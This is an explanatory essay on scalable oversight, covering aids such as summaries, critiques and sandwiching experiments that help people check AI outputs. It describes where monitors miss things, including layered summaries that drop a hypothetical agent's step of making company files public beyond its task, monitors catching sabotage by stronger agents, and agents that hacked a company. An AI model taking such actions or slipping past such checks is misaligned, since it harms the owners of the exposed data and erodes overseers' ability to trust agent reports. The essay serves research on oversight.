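# Making unreadable AI outputs checkable: summaries, arguments and other aids to human supervision

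## Why some AI outputs cannot be checked by reading them, and what an aid must do

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, computer programs and long records of their own work. The supervisor, the person who decides whether to accept such an output, cannot always check it by reading it. An aid is anything added to an output, or made from it, that helps a person evaluate it, such as a summary, a list of flaws, an argument for the opposite answer, a source passage or a version of the proof that a computer can check. In AI safety, this subject is part of scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires.

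An aid may make people more willing to accept outputs without making them better at spotting the bad ones. This failure is easy to miss if most of the outputs are good, because people's overall accuracy will still look respectable.

Sometimes people cannot check AI outputs by reading them because there are too many. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. A referee who reviewed one a week would need almost fourteen years. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release industrial pollution. Their language is partisan (the two have argued against mechanised proof since 1979), but it is hard to dispute their central point that human attention is finite and so many manuscripts use it up. AI companies may be facing the same problem internally, where models already write most of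 the new code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of outputs to overwhelm human oversight long before the outputs exceed what an expert could understand.

Even a short output can be too hard to check for a reader who lacks the expertise. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, describes a student who can recite the ε–δ definition, the formal definition of a limit, but cannot use it. That student may struggle to judge an AI-written argument that relies on the definition, even if it is only half a page long and a lecturer would find it easy. Writing style used to offer some help. The mathematician Terence Tao remarks in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, and that this signal no longer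 works with AI.

Training can also push outputs into a form people cannot follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct solutions. It became accurate, but its solutions looked very different from human ones, and people with limited time found them hard to evaluate. According to OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*, evaluators made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. The problems were at grade-school level, so a lack of expertise does not explain the errors. The likely reason is that a reward for the answer alone puts no pressure on the steps to stay readable. The solutions lost what Kirchner and colleagues call legibility, which is how well people can tell correct from incorrect outputs by reading them.

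In practice the causes mix. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among those 372 and tried to read the paper. He had the expertise and only one manuscript to read, but he said that as a journal editor he would have binned it. The cause matters because no aid addresses all of them. A summary shortens a long log, but it doesn't help a reader who doesn't know the relevant law or medicine.

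### Right, and understood

Checking that an output is right is different from understanding why it is right. Mathematicians believe OpenAI's 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow is correct, but in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) they said they had learned very little from it. A reader can also follow every step of an argument, feel that it all makes sense, and miss a false step.

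Some writers deny that checking can be separated from understanding. For DeMillo and Lipton, a theorem becomes credible only after people have read, attacked, generalised and absorbed it, so solving without understanding produces dead artefacts. Bodkin and colleagues take a similar view from engineering. They hold that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and want auditors to examine researchers orally, without AI help, on the work they have approved. Both positions make sense if the aim is to sustain a discipline or a research team. They seem too strong for the narrower decision to accept or reject an output, since people rightly accept many results on the basis of a check that explains nothing. Kirchner and colleagues say that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. But the supervisor must still understand the question well enough to see that the output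 answers it, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement will pass every test of its logic.

An aid also differs from an account of how the model arrived at its answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, separate an explanation's faithfulness (whether it reflects the system's actual reasoning) from whether it lets a person verify the answer. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct the justification afterwards. Such a justification is unfaithful, but it may still help someone check the answer. The weights of a large linear model are completely faithful but almost useless to someone deciding on a single case. An aid is therefore different from the model's private reasoning (the working text it produces on the way to an answer) and from the products of interpretability (the study of a network's internals). Those can help people find out what sort of system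 they are dealing with, or why it goes wrong, but an aid has to help them check a particular output.

### Why aids could work at all

Someone looking for two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 could try dividing it by each prime in order, and would fail 22 times before reaching 83. But if an untrustworthy stranger offers 83 and 97 as the answer, a single multiplication shows that it is correct, without any need to trust the stranger.

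In computer science, NP is a large class of problems whose solutions come with a certificate that anyone can check quickly, however long the solution took to find. Fok and Weld give the example of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two joined points match. Finding a colouring can take a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one only requires looking at each link once. Whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly is an open question, known as P versus NP. Most proposals for scalable oversight rest on a similar, informal hope that judging a piece of work takes less ability than producing it.

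The factoring example also shows a limit to this hope. A claim that a number has factors is easy to support if true, but a claim that it has none, as with the prime 8,053, needs some other kind of evidence, because a pair of numbers that fails to multiply to 8,053 rules out only that pair. In much the same way, pointing to a bug supports the claim that a program has one, but the claim that it has none needs other evidence. A great deal of work also has no certificate at all. *Ascertaining Learning* makes this its main objection to the idea that AI can generate while humans verify. It argues that oversight is easier than generation where an easy check exists, but that unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments have no such check, so the verifier needs to be nearly as competent as the author. These are also the tasks for which people most want the AI's help.

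Any aid must therefore be easier to check than the output itself, and people must also be able to check the link between the two.

Fok and Weld use a maze to illustrate why an aid must make checking easy. If an AI says only that a path leads from the entrance to the exit, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it. But if the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, drawing the path to the recommended exit no longer helps much, because the person would still have to find the shortest routes to the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest paths to all three would restore the benefit. Whether something is an aid therefore depends on the question.

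Fok and Weld also reviewed 29 task settings from earlier experiments on people deciding with AI advice. In all five settings where they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Three of the other 24 showed a similar gain, but the AI's recommendation and confidence score produced it without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but it is not an independent test, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published.

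Many aids that are easy to read lack a checkable link to the original output. A supervisor who sees only a one-page summary of a thousand-page log cannot know what it leaves out. A quotation with its location is better because anyone can look it up. Even a formal proof needs this link, because checking it verifies the accompanying paper only if the two correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge-led team found that the computer-checked version of the Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the paper it accompanied, although the team's leader thinks the checked version does contain a solution.

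*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that verification must take less effort than uncritical acceptance. This is impossible if taken literally, because nothing takes less effort than clicking "approve". But uncritical acceptance is the alternative an aid has to compete with. An aid that cuts a check from an hour to ten minutes meets the condition above, yet a busy supervisor may still skip the check. Experiments reviewed in the paper found that people engaged more when checking took less effort and when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious to them.

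### What to measure

A supervisor's accuracy alone does not show whether an aid works. Suppose she must judge 100 outputs, of which 80 are right. Unaided, she accepts 90% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones. With an aid, she accepts 98% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy rises slightly, from 82% to 82.4%, but she now accepts 16 wrong outputs instead of 10.

| | Unaided | With the aid |
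|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 72 | 78.4 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Correct verdicts, of 100 | 82 | 82.4 |
| Wrong outputs as a share of those accepted | 12% | 17% |

The aid has only made her more likely to accept outputs, whether they are right or wrong. She now catches a fifth of the errors, down from half, and her false acceptances (wrong outputs that she passes as right) have risen from 10 to 16. It would still be truthful to report an improvement in accuracy, from 82% to 82.4%, because she also rejects fewer right outputs.

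The apparent gain also depends on the share of outputs that are right. The aid raises the supervisor's accuracy by 8 percentage points on right outputs and lowers it by 30 on wrong ones, so it improves her overall accuracy only when more than about 79% of outputs are right. In a test set split evenly between right and wrong outputs, it would lower her accuracy from 70% to 59%. An experimenter can thus make an aid look helpful or harmful by choosing how many wrong outputs to include, even if the supervisor behaves the same way. If accepting a wrong output does twice the damage of rejecting a right one, the aid does more harm than good even when 80% of outputs are right.

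So an experiment should report acceptance of right outputs and rejection of wrong ones separately. It should also compare the aided person with both the unaided person and the AI alone, which here means accepting everything, with 80 correct verdicts and 20 false acceptances. Leaving out the AI alone makes many aids look better than they are, because when the AI is better than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their accuracy. Fok and Weld point to a set of studies in which explanations improved on people's unaided decisions, but the team never outperformed the AI alone. They call it naive to think that those people were overseeing the AI.

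Time and confidence also belong on the list, because they can change when accuracy does not. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for reviewing an AI agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Saving time is a benefit, but the extra confidence is harmful if it persuades someone to skip a second look.

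Over-reliance is the supervisor's mistake of following wrong advice when she could have found out that it was wrong. False acceptance describes only the outcome, so it can happen without over-reliance. If she is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, as in an example from Fok and Weld, deferring to the AI is sensible even in the rare case when it is wrong.

### Sandwiching

All of these measures require someone to know which outputs were right, and no one knows this for an output that nobody can check. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. They then look for a way for the less capable group to reproduce the experts' judgments without the experts' help. The experts are involved only at the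 end, to supply the ground truth.

Her running example was health advice from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about illness and could perhaps have given better advice than strangers on the internet, but it was just as likely to imitate those strangers. The challenge was for people with no medical training to get reliably good advice from it without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Doctors could check afterwards whether they had succeeded, and a method that worked might carry over to questions where no expert knows better than the model.

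A commenter on Cotra's post objected that business owners who know no contract law and lawyers who don't know what the owners want have been in this position for centuries, and nobody has found a good solution. Cotra guessed that techniques that had worked across several fields and levels of human skill would probably keep working once the model surpassed the best experts. She may be right, but a sandwiching experiment can't test that guess, because it always needs experts who are more capable than the model.

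Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran a first, simplified version in 2022 using two multiple-choice tests. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY has questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, so they were short of time. The aid was conversation with a chat assistant, a 52-billion-parameter model that was often wrong. Participants could question it however they liked, but could not retrain it or look inside it. The researchers used published answer keys in place of the experts.

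Five people worked on each test, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The analysis excluded one person from each group who had scored higher unaided than the model at its best: one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY. This was reasonable because the sandwiching design requires participants who do worse than the model on their own, but it also removed the two people the assistant was least likely to help.

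| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant beat both comparisons by a clear margin, which doesn't happen with most aids. On QuALITY, they asked the assistant for a quotation from the story and then looked it up, or searched the text for an odd word the assistant had used. On MMLU, there was no text to search, so they asked the assistant about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, and looked for contradictions. The weighted vote did better on QuALITY, where people could trace claims to a source. This is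 consistent with the need for a checkable link, but the tests differ in too many other ways to prove it.

The 2022 experiment used a model far weaker than today's. It was an easy case even then, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which of their methods worked. No supervisor of a truly uncheckable output gets that feedback. A single accuracy figure also cannot show how often the assistant talked a participant out of a right answer.

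The confidence results are less encouraging. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, from slightly below people's actual accuracy to slightly above it. On QuALITY it rose from 38% to 75%, close to their actual accuracy. But of the MMLU answers on which the group's combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, only 81% were correct.

Bowman and colleagues print one of the conversations that went wrong, in which a participant had to work out which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. When asked about the laissez-faire style, the assistant replied that it had produced the least work, and that authoritarian leadership came second and democratic leadership first. When asked afresh about the authoritarian style, it ranked that one last. Cross-examination is meant to catch contradictions like this, but the participant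 answered "democratic" when the correct answer was "authoritarian".

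## Summaries of material too long to read: from whole books to agent logs

The participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment had no time to read a 5,000-word story, but they could search it for a quotation. Searching gets harder as the material grows. A novel may be a hundred thousand words long, and the log of an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser) can be a hundred times longer. A summary is the obvious aid, but someone has to check it too, and checking it properly means reading the material it was supposed to replace. In 2021 a team at OpenAI tried to get around this problem.

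### Summarising a book in layers

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) wanted to train GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Such training requires people to judge many of the model's attempts, and their labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a single book.

So they divided the task. A simple program split each book into passages of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), about 200 for an average book, and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined neighbouring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This continued until one summary covered the whole book, usually after three rounds of summarising summaries. At each step, the model's input also included earlier summaries from the same level, to provide some context from earlier in the story.

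People supervised the model one step at a time. They wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model learned from their preferences. To judge a step, they considered only its input, which was a short passage at the bottom level or a series of summaries at higher levels. They could therefore train the model on books they had never read. At the bottom level, reading a passage took about two and a half minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took about another minute and a half. Reading and summarising a whole book took more than 50 times as long as one of these tasks.

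To judge the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues still needed people who had read the books. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse.

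### What each level loses

The finished summaries, rated by people who knew the book, also got significantly lower ratings than the individual steps, where people compared each summary with its immediate input. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. People may also hold a summary of a book to a higher standard than a summary of a page. If accumulated errors explain most of the gap, it is a rough measure of what a supervisor misses by checking only the individual steps.

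An error in a model's summary of *Pride and Prejudice* shows how this happens. In one passage someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller at the next level up would see a clear sentence about a marriage proposal. Under the rules of the task, the labeller would be right to approve a summary that repeated the proposal, because it would be faithful to its input.

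Information can also be lost when no single step contains a mistake. If a novel builds resentment between two characters through small details, each may be too minor for a chapter summary, so the resentment is missing from the final summary. A clue in a mystery may be dropped because it looks unimportant until the end. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* didn't mention his presidency.

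The model also added details that weren't in the text. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* included characters from the main trilogy who don't appear in the prequel. When the researchers changed the names in a *Harry Potter* book, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort". Filling gaps with what usually happens would be a particular problem in summaries of agent logs, because the supervisor most needs to know about anything unusual.

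Human judgment also got worse at higher levels. Labellers agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the original text when something looked contradictory or confusing, but the models of the time could not take in enough text, and the change would have complicated the labellers' task. Consulting the original would probably have caught some errors, but it might not have caught the marriage proposal, because nothing about that sentence looks confusing.

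### From novels to agent logs

GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time. Later models can take in hundreds of thousands, which is enough for most novels, but the records that people now need to check have grown even faster. The UK government's AI Security Institute analysed almost 6,400 agent transcripts from its recent tests, each equivalent to dozens of pages. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, analysed a single agent run of 13 million tokens. After OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

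Anthropic adapted the layered method to monitor how customers used a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, explain that some misuse can't be detected from a single interaction. A request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from someone running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Their system first reduces each interaction to a few hundred tokens. It then combines up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on that user's overall activity, with citations to representative interactions. The researchers gave the summarising model a list of harms to look for, with descriptions and examples, and instructed it to flag anything else that was overtly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy components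 for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough for deciding whether the activity was harmful, and 98% complete enough. These results are better than one might expect from the novels, perhaps because the summariser had a narrower job. But small error rates add up in a layered system. At 98%, about six of the summaries behind a report on 300 interactions would be too incomplete, and if only one interaction contains the harm, its summary might be among those six.

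Sumers and colleagues give no comparable figure for the user-level reports, which they say are harder to assess, but they call the reports highly reliable based on their reviewers' experience. A reviewer read the report first and, if it seemed to indicate a violation, checked the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This is a good way to avoid punishing innocent users, but a much weaker way to catch harm that a report left out, because the reviewer would have had no reason to open the underlying interactions.

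The agent being supervised may also be more capable than the model summarising its work. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers from September 2025, describes a study in which layered summaries helped weaker models detect sabotage by stronger agents. On complex scenarios, the monitors scored only 0.87 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, searches transcripts for a behaviour the user describes, such as flattery or cheating. It first turns the description into a detailed set of rules for recognising the behaviour. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, points out that human experts can review these rules. A model then reads each transcript separately to answer the user's question, and a later step groups the answers. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives the example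 of asking whether an agent tried to open files that don't exist, and then sorting the failures by cause. Because the model answers from the original text, relevant details aren't lost in earlier rounds of general summarising.

Some of Docent's findings were easy to confirm independently. *Introducing Docent* reports that the tool helped researchers discover that software packages were missing from the environment of InterCode, a test for coding agents. When they added the packages, the share of tasks that GPT-4o solved rose from 68.6% to 78%. Transluce also used Docent to work out why GPT-5.1 Codex had scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, another test of agents. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the newer model ran out of time on 49% of its attempts, against 29% for the older one. Readers can accept both findings without trusting a summary, because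 adding the packages raised the InterCode score and the timeouts can be counted. But these successes don't show how many problems the tool missed.

### General and tailored summaries

Wu and colleagues ran a small comparison between general summaries and summaries written with a question in mind. They took 100 questions about books and film scripts, gave the model the question at every level, and told it to answer or else to summarise whatever was relevant. Marking the results themselves, they judged 29 of the questions correctly answerable from these summaries, against 10 from general summaries. Another 8 were partly answerable or could be inferred from the question-specific summaries, and 12 from the general ones. Neither figure could have reached 100, because some of the texts in the dataset belonged to the wrong book, but the difference is still large. The question-specific method also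 took a lot of computation, since the model had to summarise the entire book again for each new question.

Tailoring a summary works only if the supervisor knows what to ask. Suppose an agent takes 2,400 steps overnight to speed up a company's weekly sales report. At step 1,731 it can't download a file it needs, so it makes the company's storage folder readable by anyone on the internet. It then downloads the file and carries on, never changing the setting back. The next morning the supervisor gets a general summary, made in layers like the summaries of the novels.

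| Level | What remains of the action |
|---|---|
| Log, step 1,731 | The agent makes the storage folder public |
| Summary of steps 1,729 to 1,740 | "Fixed an access error and downloaded the reference data" |
| Summary of steps 1,681 to 1,800 | "Resolved several set-up problems" |
| Summary of the whole run | Nothing |

She reads in the final summary that the report now takes six minutes instead of forty and that all the tests pass. Both claims are true and link to the right places in the log. Each summary is also a fair account of the text below it.

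If she asks whether the agent deleted or overwrote any data, the correct answer is no, and she will probably feel more confident than before. If she asks whether it changed who can read the company's files, the answer will include step 1,731, but she will ask that only if she has thought of the possibility, perhaps because it happened to someone else. If she asks for everything the agent changed outside its own working folder, the answer will also include that step, even if she has never thought about permissions. Asking about a broad kind of effect is therefore probably a better default than asking about a particular suspicion, although the answer will be longer.

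The supervisor could ask the model to find anything that deserves her attention, as Anthropic does when it asks for unlisted harms. But while buying explosives looks bad to almost everyone, whether it is wrong to make a folder public depends on what is in it and what the company wants. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether models can find decisions that have to be judged in context like this. They collected 100 real programming sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent decided, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. They then gave a model the log up to the objection and asked which decision the user ought to verify. In the best result, the model pointed to at least one of the relevant passages in 61% of cases.

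The task was harder with longer logs. For three of the models, the average success rate fell from 66.7% on the shortest third of logs to 42.2% on the longest third. The longest logs were around 86,000 tokens, far shorter than a run of 13 million tokens.

Real failures can also be of a kind that nobody thought to ask about. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-examines a public collection of failed agent runs that researchers had labelled with the agent and step responsible. In 45% of the failures in one part of the collection, the AI provider's content filter had crashed the run, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The existing labels had no way to represent this. Asking which agent made the mistake would not have revealed the cause, because no agent had made it.

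### Checking for what is missing

A reader can check a claim in a summary by following a link to its source, but such links don't reveal events that the summary leaves out. In medicine, where hospitals already use AI to summarise patients' records, omissions may be more common than invented statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. In another evaluation it cites, of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, the two problems were almost equally common: 47% of summaries contained omissions and 42% contained invented statements.

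Links can still help indirectly by making the original easier to explore. Sun and colleagues built a tool that groups the events in a log by activity and links each event to its source. When the three models used this view instead of the raw log, their average success rate at finding decisions in the longest logs rose from about 42% to 53%, though they still missed almost half. Because the readers were AI models, it is uncertain how much the view would help a person.

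Random spot checks don't depend on what the summariser included. They work well for behaviour that recurs, so they may catch a click farm. If 5% of the steps in a log are suspicious, a supervisor who reads 60 steps at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But spot checks are very unlikely to find a single bad command. In the sales report example, a supervisor who reads 60 of the 2,400 steps has a 2.5% chance of seeing step 1,731.

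A program can sometimes do better by searching the whole log for one kind of event. Pilditch and colleagues' tool, Transect, uses such programs to extract recorded facts, such as messages from the human operator, without using a model to interpret them. A similar program could list every change of permissions, but someone must decide to look for permissions, and the program must recognise every way of changing them. Pilditch and colleagues noted that their program for tracing how agents had shared files missed exchanges made through certain typed commands and direct messages.

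Another possible remedy is to get a second summary and compare it with the first. If each summary had a one in five chance of omitting some fact, and the chances were independent, both would omit it only one time in 25. But two summaries from the same model are unlikely to be independent. Wu and colleagues found that splitting the same book at different points produced summaries that differed in their details, but such summaries may still overlook the same kinds of thing.

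A model can label an agent's outputs consistently and still be wrong. In Pilditch and colleagues' 13-million-token run, an agent tried to write a machine-learning paper. A model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and gave 82% of them the same research-activity label every time. The researchers stress that this shows the labels are repeatable, and that only something like a comparison with human experts could show they are right. Just two outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses. The agent may rarely have formed any, or the model may have missed them, since it could give each output only one label. The researchers therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

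The main agent had also delegated much of its work to other agents, which generated 89% of the tokens. Transect classified these agents by their instructions, which may not match what they did. An agent's own report on its work may also differ from what it did, a problem discussed later for AI-written code.

A second opinion on a summary is more useful if it comes from a different source. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary. For a new patient, their system takes the 100 sentences the model ranks as most important, uses a language model to identify which of them the AI-written summary doesn't cover, and presents those as possible omissions.

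A test on 25 admissions compared the system with one in which a general-purpose language model judged importance. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suggestions from each system without knowing which had made them. On average, 5.6 of the trained system's suggestions per summary were meaningful omissions according to at least one clinician, compared with 3.3 of the other system's. The check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents per summary. Of the remedies described here, this one has the best evidence that it can find omissions without anyone naming the missing fact.

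*COVERAGE-TRACE*, by contrast, checks whether a summary covers a particular fact, which someone must choose first. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) replace that fact in the source with alternatives and use a language model to measure how much less or more likely the summary becomes. The likelihood should change more if the summary covers the fact than if it omits it. The three researchers tested this on 80 matched pairs of summaries, and caution that the score also depends on the summary's wording.

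We can't tell from Lin and colleagues' results how many omissions remained, because the clinicians saw only ten suggestions per system for each patient. If clinicians routinely leave something important out of their summaries, the trained model will also learn to rank it low. Training the model also required an archive of summaries by clinicians who had cared for the patients. Supervisors of agents have no comparable archive, and a log may matter because the agent did something that nobody had seen before.

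## Written critiques: from marked summaries to code review

Lin and colleagues' system listed possible omissions for clinicians, who only had to decide whether each one mattered. A critique does the same for any kind of flaw. It is a written comment that points to a specific flaw, such as a false claim in a summary or a bug in a program.

CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques, reviewed a short program that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT commented that someone could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name. A reader who had missed the problem can confirm it in seconds, because "/safedir-old" also begins with "/safedir". Without the comment, she would have had to think of a way around the check herself.

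With a written critique, the supervisor can check whether one alleged flaw is real instead of judging the whole output. This helps a supervisor who knows less than the AI, because confirming a bug is usually easier than finding it. However, a critic's failure to find a flaw is evidence that the output is sound only to the extent that the critic would have found a flaw if there were one.

### Learning to criticise summaries

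*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of this idea. The task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Labellers wrote example summaries, and the researchers trained a model to imitate them. Labellers then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a new model to write both summaries and critiques. In later rounds, the model also learned to predict whether a summary had a flaw and whether people would find a given critique valid and helpful. In one training example, the model had placed a story about a "king Steve" in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

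Saunders and colleagues tested whether the model's critiques helped people by asking labellers to write as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some labellers worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by the model. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot.

Labellers found about 50% more flaws with help, in roughly the same time. When the model wrote the summary, they found something to criticise in 78% of cases, up from 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

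These figures alone don't show that the labellers were judging better, because someone who sees eight complaints may agree with a few out of politeness or haste. The planted flaws are a better test, because the people who planted them knew what they were. Labellers found these flaws 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the labellers weren't simply complaining more.

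This is good evidence that critiques can help people reject wrong outputs, though the labellers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also fairly easy, taking people up to about ten minutes, and many of the extra critiques concerned minor omissions.

### Detecting a flaw without stating it

A critic is less useful if it can tell that an answer is poor but can't explain why. To check for this problem, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: producing an answer, telling good answers from bad ones, and describing flaws.

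They put all three abilities on the same scale by having the model write two summaries and then choosing one. The average quality of a single summary measured the model's ability to produce answers. To measure its ability to tell good from bad, they picked the summary that the model considered less likely to have a flaw. To measure its ability to write critiques, they had it criticise both summaries, asked a person how serious each criticism was, and picked the summary whose criticism was less serious. If the summaries picked using the model's judgement are better than those picked using its critiques, the model is apparently detecting problems it doesn't state.

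They found this gap for summaries, and it did not shrink in larger models. The results on artificial tasks were mixed. A type of logic puzzle also showed a gap, but critiques did better than the model's own judgement on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The comparison favours critiques because a person, or a program with the right answer in the artificial tasks, checks whether they are valid.

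If a critic says that an output is flawed but not how, a supervisor has nothing to check. The problem could be worse in training. If people penalise only the flaws that a critic can explain to them, the model being trained has no reason to avoid the others and may learn to produce outputs that look good but aren't.

However, a gap can appear even when the model hasn't identified a particular flaw and left it out. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might associate a labeller's writing style with poor summaries. It would then have no flaw to state.

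In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI later looked for the same gap in code. They trained models to judge whether someone had inserted a bug into a program, then looked at the 10% of cases where the largest model was most confidently wrong. Their critics still caught the bug in about 54% of those cases. A model's yes-or-no judgement is therefore a poor measure of what it could notice, and perhaps writing a critique helps to find the flaw. McAleese and colleagues left the size of the gap an open question.

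### CriticGPT and the bugs it invented

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, using people's ratings of critiques. A rater who can't find a bug can't tell whether a critique has missed it, so the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered code, knowing what was wrong with it. The team trained a second model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to score well with it.

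The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years of Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The second set was probably easier for the human reviewers, since it contained only bugs that a person had already found. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely beat the model. They attribute the contractors' lower scores mainly to writing fewer comments.

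A longer list of comments is more likely to include the real bug, but also an invented one. In its review of the "/safedir" program, CriticGPT also criticised the program for opening files only for reading, which was not a serious fault. To control this trade-off, the researchers had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques for each program and selected the one with the highest score, which was its predicted rating plus a bonus for the number of passages it criticised. A larger bonus produced critiques that caught more real bugs but also invented more false ones.

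Contractors who worked with CriticGPT received its comments in advance and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added any. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. These critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those people wrote alone.

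The tests described so far used code known to contain a bug, so they can't measure how often a critique would lead someone to reject correct code. A critic also argues only against an output, whereas the experiments in the next section add an adviser who defends it.

McAleese and colleagues measured people's verdicts directly in one experiment and found that critiques did not significantly improve them. They took difficult problems from programming competitions and paired a solution that passed the official tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was which, without running the code. The researchers suspect that the critiques did not help more because they had sampled many solutions to find each pair, but only one critique per solution. They also used an early version of the critic, so a later one might do better. Still, people found these problems hard to judge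 on their own, and an aid is most valuable for such problems.

### Why the Codex reviewer leaves bugs unmentioned

By late 2025, AI critics had become part of everyday programming. Developers usually propose a change to shared code as a "pull request", which others review before merging it into the main program. OpenAI built an AI reviewer for pull requests from the same model as its coding agent, Codex. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the reviewer was handling over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

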